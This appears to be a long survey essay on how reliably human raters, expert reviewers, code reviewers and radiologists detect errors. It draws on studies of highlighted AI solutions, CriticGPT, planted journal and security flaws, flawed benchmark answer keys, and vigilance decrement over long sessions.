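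Another solution on that page sets up a problem about a fog bank correctly but gives 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Five of eight people accepted it. To catch the error, they had to redo the multiplication or at least notice that the product must end in 7. A further solution concerns a music festival that costs ¥420. A youth club will pay a fifth, and the organizer has ¥90. The solution calculates the club's share (¥84) but never subtracts it, so it gives the shortfall as ¥330 instead of ¥246. Every sum in it is correct, and there is no false line to point to because the error is an omitted step. Both people who saw it accepted it.

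An early mistake is also hard to see because the later steps follow from it. A rater who only checks whether each line follows from the one before will approve everything after the mistake. Solving the problem independently would expose the wrong answer, but that takes as long as the original work, which is seconds for the banana problem and could be days for a research proof.

### Students with two minutes per solution

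These examples come from an experiment by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) in *HoT*. The researchers had language models mark the key facts in a question and the phrases in the answer that drew on them, and displayed both as coloured highlights, which they expected to make checking easier.

Sixty-three undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten solutions to school-level maths problems and questions about short passages. Half of the solutions in the pool were wrong. Some students saw only highlighted solutions, and the others saw the same solutions without highlights. All the students had up to two minutes per solution and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

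Overall, the students gave 595 verdicts, took about 56 seconds on each and were right 74.6% of the time. Accuracy differed greatly between the groups.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Wrong answers flagged | 55% | 72% |
| Right answers flagged | 16% | 21% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The last two rows are calculated from the group averages, so they are rough. Students with highlights were faster, more inclined to approve answers, and probably a little worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. The highlights showed which facts the model had used, but not any facts it had overlooked or steps it had left out.

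The students varied widely. If the spreads that Nguyen and colleagues report are standard deviations across students, the difference on right answers could easily be chance, while the difference on wrong answers probably isn't. But part of the difference on wrong answers may come from the scoring, because the researchers recorded an answer as flagged when a student ran out of time. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would raise both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate.

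Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights raise the share of correct verdicts when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If 10 of 100 answers were wrong, students with highlights would give about 82 correct verdicts, compared with 78 without. But they would also approve 4.5 wrong answers instead of 2.8, so highlights are worse when the goal is to find errors.

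Some of the missed errors were obvious. Two of four students accepted a model's solution to a problem about yearly pay that had a plumber working about 200 weeks, or 1,203 days, in a year. Two of four also rejected a correct solution that only required adding two-thirds of 144 to 144. With so few people per item, these cases prove little, but they suggest that some students weren't following the steps at all. The researchers had already discarded answers given in under five seconds, because some students had clicked at random to finish.

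Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One question is how many years the Dutch were at war, based on a passage that gives the dates as 1623 to 1624. The model answered one, but the answer key has two. Students who accepted the model's answer count as having missed an error, so the true detection rate may be somewhat higher than the reported one.

### Experts reading long answers

Experts often do better. In *FindTheFlaws*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues had specialists annotate model-written answers in medicine, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. They then compared the annotations with the judgements of other specialists.

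| What the experts judged | Wrong items flagged | Right items flagged | Named the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Sentences in arguments about Lojban grammar | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 7% | 60% |

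The surgery row shows the majority verdict of three clinicians, and the other rows show single experts. The last column gives the share of flawed items for which an AI model judged that the expert had described the same fault as the reference annotation. In law and programming, this share is far below the detection rate. Some of these experts probably rejected a flawed item for a bad reason, and others may have found a real fault that the reference annotation didn't mention.

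Recchia and colleagues chose the medical questions so that the model, a version of GPT-4, got 80% of them wrong, and they left out any question whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search. A clinician who accepted most of the answers therefore accepted mostly wrong ones. The clinicians' d' comes to about 1.3, similar to that of the students without highlights, though the two tasks otherwise have little in common.

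More time might not have settled these cases. The clinicians who wrote the reference annotations could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, but two clinicians answering the same question agreed only 61% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The exam is American and most of the clinicians trained in Britain, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between American and British medical practice. The table leaves out those 97 questions.

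Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the questions. One clinician, who worked through the whole set, then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and with the official answer 58% of the time, up from 46%. These rates hardly changed for the nine doctors who shared the other role. The warning came at a fixed point, so practice or a different mix of questions could also explain the first clinician's improvement.

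The sentence-level results look better partly because the researchers excluded sentences on which the original reviewers disagreed. These made up about a fifth of the surgery sentences and included many of the hardest cases. Judging sentences separately also hides how false alarms add up over a whole argument. The legal expert flagged about 4% of sound sentences. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, an expert would flag at least one sentence in 38% of entirely sound 13-sentence arguments.

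Experts found errors hardest to pin down when the conclusion was right, which gives a reader little reason to recheck the steps. In one test, every argument reached the correct verdict on a program but gave faulty reasons. A second programmer described the same fault as the first in only 26% of cases. The figure is low partly because usually only one programmer had noticed a fault, and the researchers used that person's comment as the reference. But *FindTheFlaws* also reports, from the researchers' own reading of the cases, that programmers often missed subtle errors in such arguments.

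OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, was the best AI model tested on the medical answers. It described the same error as the reference annotation in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for the clinicians. The exam questions have been public for years, so some of them may have been in o3's training data. On Lojban, o3 was the only model to match the human expert.

*FindTheFlaws* also contains flawed science solutions that experts rewrote to fool non-experts who had a calculator and the internet. These solutions would work well in a test of hurried raters, but the comparison figures for them come from AI models and so don't measure how often people are fooled.

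### Mathematicians and students reading proofs

Proofs leave out steps that their authors consider obvious, and the reader has to supply them. With every step written out, a proof should be easier to judge than a medical answer, because each line either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't.

Annie and John Selden (2003) asked eight university students to judge four short arguments, written by other students, that claimed to prove the same theorem. At first the students gave the right verdict 46% of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. After an interviewer led them back through the arguments, they were right 81% of the time. They evidently knew enough mathematics to find many of the errors but hadn't used it on the first reading. Because the study had only eight students, the exact percentages matter less than the size of the change.

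Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012) used an eye tracker to compare how 18 undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians read short proofs while judging them. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time looking at formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, as a reader would when working out why one line follows from another. In the banana problem, a reader with that habit would go back from "four times a year" to "every four months" and check whether the first follows from the second.

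The mathematicians did not always agree on which proofs were valid, even when the proofs were only a few lines long. In a follow-up with two colleagues, Inglis and Alcock asked 109 mathematicians whether one short calculus argument was valid. Roughly a quarter said it was, and the rest said it was not. Some of this disagreement is about standards, since one mathematician can see a gap where another sees an acceptable shortcut. If a rater approves such a proof, it is unclear whether they have missed an error.

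Researchers who collect graded proofs have to decide in advance how many omissions and mistakes a correct proof can contain. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, human judges marked proofs correct or incorrect and gave written reasons. Their instructions set this limit to keep them from grading too strictly. Judges could also decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. This option makes the grades more trustworthy, but it also removes some of the proofs in which an error would be easiest to miss. A commercial rater who can't skip items would have to grade them.

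After several hundred proofs, the judges also began to see a summary written by the AI model o4-mini. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after this change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the summaries had little effect on the overall rate of agreement, but it is weaker evidence about individual errors, because a summary could draw attention to some mistakes and away from others without changing that rate.

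The grades can't show how many errors the judges themselves missed.

### Planted errors in journal papers

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to test their reviewers. Unlike a crowdworker, a journal reviewer is usually a specialist, chooses how long to spend and can decline the job.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) was about to publish and introduced eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made any difference to the number of weaknesses they found.

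In a larger trial of training, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-teaching package and the rest had no training.

| Paper | Major errors found, on average | Share of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| First (before training) | 2.58 | 29% |
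| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

These averages cover all the reviewers, trained and untrained. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training had only a slight effect. The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is a standard thing to check in a clinical trial. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

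In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an American emergency medicine journal an invented paper with ten major errors. Reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance identified 17%. About two-thirds of all reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the paper's conclusions.

These percentages may understate what reviewers notice. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough to reject the paper and little reason to list the other seven. This is satisficing in Krosnick's sense, though it does no harm here if the editor rejects the paper. This explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who recommended acceptance, since they had even more reason to mention any serious flaw they had seen.

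Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If each reviewer had a 29% chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, two reviewers would catch about half of the errors and three would catch about 64%. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers tend to catch the same errors.

The trials did not count reviewers' mistaken complaints, so d' can't be calculated. But specialists who weren't limited to a few minutes still missed about seven in ten serious errors, so time pressure and unqualified raters probably don't fully explain low detection rates.

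### Errors in expert-written test questions

Similar errors get into the tests that developers use to measure AI systems, even though subject experts write the questions and answers and other experts review them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 very hard questions, appeared in 2025. That July, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own AI system to compare the answers with published research, and had human experts check a sample. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers (plus or minus about four percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. It defined an error as such a conflict, so an unclear question with a defensible answer would not count.

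One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, which physicists have made only a few atoms at a time and which lasts less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and chemists expect it to be too reactive to count as noble.

FutureHouse reported that the exam's reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. By comparison, the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* typically spent 29 minutes on a medical question and still often disagreed. In five minutes, a reviewer can judge whether a rationale sounds expert but probably can't reconstruct its reasoning.

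The exam's selection process made the reviewers' job harder. Its creators accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer, and models usually won't give an official answer that is wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models get 80% of the sound ones right. The filter would then pass 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so 21% of the questions reaching reviewers would be faulty.

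The exam's creators later commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. This is lower than FutureHouse's 29%, but the two figures measure different things, since an expert may accept an answer that a published paper contradicts or reject one that no paper addresses. Both figures are high for questions that had already passed expert review.

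Similar errors occur in mathematics, although its answers don't depend on a changing literature. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems written by mathematicians, and published a corrected version in June 2026. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure may overstate the share with a wrong official answer, because a problem can also be faulty if its wording allows more than one answer. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50.

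A careful rater scored against answer keys like these loses marks for every wrong official answer they reject.

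## How often raters catch errors in code

Raters can run a program, unlike a proof or a medical answer, but many only read the code. Even a program that works every time someone runs it can contain an error. In experiments with planted security flaws, between 3% and 68% of reviewers caught a given flaw. Much of the difference came from whether reviewers were told what kind of flaw to look for.

### Reading code and running it

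Testing code and reading it can reveal different errors. If a function that should add up a list of prices stops one item early, a reader can easily miss the mistake because the loop looks like any other, but a test with three prices gives the wrong total. A program might also copy a customer's password into a log file whenever the database reports an error. Ordinary tests pass because everything else works, but a reader who reaches that line can see where the password goes.

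A test also covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying a billion a second would take nearly 600 years, so testers choose a few. A test can expose the error in the "/safedir" code only if someone thinks to try "/safedir2", and raters who write their own tests, as in Wen and colleagues' programming task, may not think of it.

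To compare reading with testing, Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. They used three methods:

- **Code reading:** work out what each short piece of code does, combine the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compare that with the specification.
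- **Functional testing:** devise tests from the specification and run them.
- **Structural testing:** inspect the code and write tests until every statement has run at least once.

The programs contained 34 faults, some seeded and some made by the original programmers. The professionals found the most faults, and found them faster, by reading the code. Functional testing came second. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other group the method made no difference. Readers found more of the faults in how parts of a program pass information to each other, while functional testers found more of those that made a program take the wrong step or take a step at the wrong time.

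Testers were also worse at judging how much they had missed. Basili recalls in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (1997) that the professionals who read code correctly estimated that they had found about half of the faults, while functional testers wrongly thought they had found nearly all of them. Afterwards, more than 90% of the participants believed that functional testing had worked best. A rater whose tests all pass may likewise feel more certain than the tests justify.

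NASA's software group then made reading part of its normal process, but the number of defects barely fell. Basili suspected that developers read less carefully because they expected testing to catch whatever they missed. In a follow-up experiment, developers who could not test their code read it more effectively than those who knew they could test it later. Raters who know someone else will check an answer after them may have the same reason to skim.

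In a later NASA project, two developers read all the code, and both found the same fault only 26% of the time. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how much each reader caught. If each finds a share p of the faults, independently of the other, then

faults found by both ÷ faults found by either = p / (2 − p)

If 26% of the faults found by either reader were found by both, and the readers find faults independently, each reader would find about 41% of the faults and the two together about 66%. If the 26% refers to all known faults instead, each reader would find about 51%. Both estimates of a single reader's detection rate are probably too high, because readers tend to miss the same faults.

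### Review speed and size

Reading speed affects how many defects reviewers find. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analysed two datasets, of 371 and 246 programs, from developers who logged their time and defects while reviewing their own work. Developers who reviewed more slowly removed a larger share of the defects, even after the analysis allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in their code. Someone reviewing another person's program might need longer, because they first have to understand it.

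Large changes are harder to review well. Jason Cohen (2006), whose company sold code review software, examined about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment company Cisco. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, so he recommended looking at no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. But nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, and some large ones may have been routine edits with little to find.

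### OpenAI's contractors and an AI critic

The contractors in OpenAI's 2024 study had plenty of time by these standards. Answers in the study's training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or perhaps 40 lines of code, which take 12 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. The contractors typically took about 50 minutes, including the time to write their critique.

To find out whether a language model could do better, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them. Contractors scored its critiques, and the researchers used RLHF to train it to write ones that scored highly. Most of the training examples contained bugs that contractors had inserted, so the person scoring a critique usually knew of at least one bug it should mention.

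In the main test, contractors and models reviewed code with inserted bugs. Other contractors, who had a description of each bug but did not know who had written the critiques, judged whether each critique mentioned the bug. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critique in 63% of comparisons.

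The bugs should have favored the human reviewers, since the people inserting them had tried to pick ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on similar bugs, but ChatGPT beat the contractors even without that training.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to short reviews, meaning reviews with few comments, since the contractors spent plenty of time on them. They based this explanation on reading the critiques and did not test it in an experiment.

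Even a reviewer with good judgement will catch fewer bugs if they make few comments. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and problems that did not exist. Human critiques contained far fewer of these complaints and false problems than model critiques did. Part of the gap in detection rates may therefore be because the human contractors mentioned only the problems they were sure of. The test used only code with bugs, so it didn't measure how often humans or models would have rejected sound code.

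Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did by itself. But the critic was less useful on harder code. In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to choose the one that passed, without running either. They chose correctly less often on harder problems, and critiques from an early critic model did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the mistakes in incorrect solutions to hard problems, since they had to generate many solutions to these problems to find correct ones.

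### Rechecking "flawless" answers

Contractors also used critiques from CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. The contractors found a serious problem in 24% of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, compared with 6% of a general sample that they rechecked without critiques.

Because of this difference in selection, comparing the two methods requires knowing how often CriticGPT complained. Let q be the share of "flawless" answers that it complained about. The share of all "flawless" answers in which this process exposed a serious problem is then

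0.24 × q

The result is 6%, the same as for raters working alone, if CriticGPT complained about a quarter of the answers, and 12% if it complained about half. McAleese and colleagues do not report this share, so we can't tell from these figures which method exposes more errors. CriticGPT's complaints did point to many answers worth rechecking.

Some of the problems in the 24% may not have been real, because a persuasive critique can convince a rater that a sound answer is wrong. The 6% includes only errors that a second unaided rater noticed, so answers with errors too subtle for either rater to notice still count as flawless.

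### Flaws that reviewers don't look for

Security flaws are a good test of whether reviewers miss errors because they can't recognize them or because they aren't looking for them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, mostly software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, but did not mention security.

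Each participant's code contained one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, which appears in many textbooks. The program inserted whatever a user typed directly into a database command, so an attacker could type something that changed the command. The other flaw was that the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit. After the review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

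| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it after the warning, so they knew enough to recognize it. One said they had at first been "looking mainly for good programming practices". The warning helped much less with the negative number. People know what SQL injection looks like, but to see the harm in a negative number, participants had to work out how someone might misuse it.

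The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants (52%) found. Eight of those who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken this bug for the security flaw. Similarly, a rater who finds one error in an answer may stop looking for others.

*Less is More* (2022) tested what happens when reviewers know from the start to look for security problems. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code with two flaws. The program wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can defeat.

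| What reviewers received | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction to look for security flaws | 46% | 61% |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist | 46% | 68% |

The instruction made a large difference, but adding a checklist made little or none, even though both checklists had items that pointed to the flaws. The paper describes reviewers who received the instruction as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this is an odds ratio and doesn't mean that eight times as many reviewers found one. With the instruction, the share who found the password leak rose about fifteenfold, and the share who noticed MD5 rose about threefold.

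The only person who found the password leak without the instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about this problem. Others said they had focused on other aspects of the code, overlooked the line or lacked the necessary knowledge. Even with the instruction, more than half of the reviewers missed the leak.

Developers may not realize how rarely they think about security. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on during code review, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. A project manager who asks raters whether they check for a certain kind of error may therefore get a misleading answer.

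A less direct reminder may not be enough. In *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, encouraging 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in one of three roles before a review did not significantly change how they reviewed the code.

A direct instruction could also make reviewers report more problems that aren't there. Neither experiment with planted flaws included code without a flaw, so they can't show how much false alarms rise. Braz and colleagues cite Edmundson and colleagues (2013), who hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. No one found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some of them simply flagged more readily.

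### Reviewing AI-written code at work

AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code people need to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

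By April 2026 the company had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it attributed about 90% of them to AI. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
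| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number of unreviewed ones rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

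An approval without comment doesn't prove that a reviewer skipped checking, since they may have found nothing to comment on. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Other research they cite found that developers complete changes written by AI agents faster than other changes, but accept fewer of them. How closely people check AI-written code seems to depend on the project and on how much else they have to review.

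Developers can undo, or revert, a change that causes trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the study, but this is weak evidence that reviewers still caught the serious errors. A revert happens only if someone notices the error, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix, and a subtle error may go unnoticed for months.

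The share of changes that developers revert can stay the same while more errors get past review. Suppose developers propose 100 changes in a month, and 10 contain an error. Reviewers catch 5 of these errors, and developers later revert 2 of the 5 changes with missed errors. In the same month a year later, developers propose 200 changes, and 20 contain an error. Hurried reviewers catch 4, and developers later revert 4 of the other 16. Reverts are 2% of proposed changes both times, but the number of errors that got past review has risen from 5 to 16.

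The revert rate could also have stayed low because AI wrote better code or the automated reviewers caught more errors. He and colleagues add that the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

The researchers also found that developers who completed an AI-written change were no more likely, within the next two weeks, to start a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to start a new feature there. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones in AI-written code. To find out how many errors reviewers were missing, the company could plant errors in a sample of changes or have someone with enough time recheck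 approved changes.

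## Long sessions: falling vigilance and fatigue

A rater who catches half of the errors in a day's work may have caught most of the early ones and few of the late ones. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became worse at detecting submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Psychologists have since reproduced the decline many times in the laboratory, but it appears much less reliably in ordinary work.

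### Mackworth's clock test

The RAF asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his best-known experiment in 1948. An observer sat alone and watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, one a second. The observer had to press a key whenever the pointer made a jump twice as long. These double jumps came at irregular intervals, 12 in each half-hour, or about one jump in 150. The session lasted two hours.

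| Part of the watch | Double jumps detected |
|---|---|
| First half-hour | 84% |
| Second half-hour | 74% |
| Third half-hour | 73% |
| Fourth half-hour | 72% |

Most of the loss came early, so Mackworth recommended watches of no more than 30 minutes. Annotators in He, Qi and colleagues' study took a median of 47 seconds per choice. At that pace, a rater judges about 38 pairs of chatbot replies in 30 minutes.

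Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It differs from fatigue, which builds up over hours of work or follows poor sleep, and carries over to later tasks. Someone can show a vigilance decrement half an hour into a morning's work without being tired in the ordinary sense. Boredom, the wish to be doing something else, also differs from fatigue, because a rested person can feel it within minutes.

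Practice can offset the effects of fatigue. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people labelling tweets sped up over roughly the first 25. The researchers discarded the data after the fiftieth tweet, partly because it showed possible signs of fatigue. Raters can also keep improving for much longer. In *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), people scoring spoken English agreed more and more closely with reference scores as they gained experience. If a rater's accuracy stays level through a session, practice may be hiding a decline in attention.

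### Why detection falls

In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it, which would mean that raters need rest. People rate such tasks as demanding and stressful, and both detection and blood flow to the brain fall during a watch. Detection tends to fall faster when signals come quickly or when people must compare each one with a standard held in memory.

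Other psychologists think performance declines because the task is so monotonous that people's minds wander. This would explain why varying what people look at can reduce the decrement, but it fits less well with the finding that harder tasks often produce a steeper decline.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that attention shifts away from a long task because other things become more rewarding to think about, not because a mental resource runs out. A person who keeps watching the dial gives up the chance to think about those things, and the feeling of effort reflects the growing value of what they give up. If so, a good reason to continue should restore performance without any rest. One of Mackworth's results supports this, since a telephone call during the watch asking the observer to do better raised detection for a while. Supporters of the depletion theory can answer that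 people can draw on reserves for a short time.

Failed replications of a related theory have also cast doubt on the depletion account. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted eating chocolates gave up sooner on a puzzle. They called this ego depletion, on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. Two large replications, one by 23 laboratories in 2016 and another by 36 in 2021, found effects close to zero. These results make it harder to assume that effort drains a general mental resource, but they don't show that people can watch a dial for two hours without getting worse, because the experiments tested whether a short task impairs performance on a different task that follows.

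The observers may also have become more reluctant to press the key. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory applied signal detection theory to long watches and argued that much of the decline came from a shift in criterion, with little or no loss of sensitivity. An observer who has learned that double jumps are rare requires stronger evidence before reporting one.

A loss of sensitivity is hard to distinguish from a growing reluctance to report signals because observers raise so few false alarms. Suppose an observer detects 84% of signals early in a watch and flags 1 of 100 ordinary events. The sensitivity, d', is 3.32. Later the observer is just as able to tell signals from ordinary events but more reluctant to report them, and detects 72%. The expected false-alarm rate would then be about 0.3%, so another 100 ordinary events would probably produce no false alarms. The formula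 can't use a rate of zero, so researchers commonly count half a false alarm instead. That gives a d' of 3.16, so sensitivity appears to have fallen when it hasn't changed. In 2016, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that problems of this kind undermine much of the evidence for a true loss of sensitivity.

### Scoring, labelling and grading

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) is the closest test in ordinary rating work. In it, 72 raters scored recorded answers to the speaking section of the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. They worked under four schedules that differed in the length of the shift and of each unbroken session. Of the roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had agreed scores, which served as gold labels.

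Raters on shorter shifts or in shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, so scores from long shifts were still usable. Even the best schedule kept raters working well beyond Mackworth's limit, since each session was as long as his full watch. Scoring speech is more varied than watching a pointer, and every recording needs a response. It also differs from error detection, because a rater can give a sensible score for fluency without noticing any mistake.

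An item's position also matters in shorter jobs. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgements depended on the order in which they saw the items. In an earlier study by the same group, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The researchers point out that the truth is hard to define for such labels. A change during the session therefore shows that annotators' standards moved, but not that their later labels were worse.

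Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied a much larger sample of university grading in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*. The records came from Canvas, the software one large American university uses to manage courses. Canvas lists students' work alphabetically by surname by default, and many instructors grade it in that order. Work graded later got lower marks and harsher, less polite comments. Students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site.

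Pei and colleagues also found more complaints about work graded later, which they treat as a sign of poorer grading. However, students with lower marks have more reason to complain, so complaints might rise even if the later grades were just as accurate. These graders became more critical over time, which doesn't fit the expectation that tired raters let more errors pass. An instructor who has read the same mistake 40 times may be less forgiving of it, or may just be irritable.

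### Radiologists in the laboratory

Medical images allow a better test because later examinations can establish which patients were ill. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six laboratory studies in which radiologists and other trained readers looked for cancers, fractures or lung nodules.

In the longer sessions, the share of abnormal images that readers caught fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by eight points over 100 chest X-rays. Over 60 X-rays of bones, readers caught about as many fractures as before but correctly cleared many more of the normal images, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to flag a fracture. In sessions of 27 mammograms (X-rays of the breast), readers got better at both catching abnormal images and clearing normal ones, as one would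 expect from practice. In the studies that recorded reading time, readers spent 9% to 23% less time per case as sessions went on.

The set-up may partly explain the collapse on the CT scans. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention lapsed could miss a nodule, as Mackworth's observers missed a jump. Most of the studies also used only a few case orders, so some harder cases may have fallen near the end.

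### A million mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35. If both readers work through a batch in the same order and lose vigilance as they go, they will be least vigilant on the same cases. If one reader reverses the order, someone fresh should see every case.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomized trial with 360 readers at 46 centres and nearly 1.2 million women (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*).

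| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reversing the order of the cases made no difference, apparently because readers lost little vigilance. Individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, but the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases.

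At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have masked an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it. A more serious concern is that the batches may have been too short to show an effect. Forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial did not record breaks.

In their 2024 analysis, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues dealt with this by using the time of every decision to join batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes. They followed sessions of up to 200 cases, more than two hours' work for most readers. They also estimated how many cancers readers had missed by counting those found in the three years after screening. Again, detection did not fall significantly. The time readers spent on a case fell from 74 seconds to 55 by the end. They wrongly recalled 4.7% of healthy women early in the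 day's first session, but only 3.5% after the ninetieth case.

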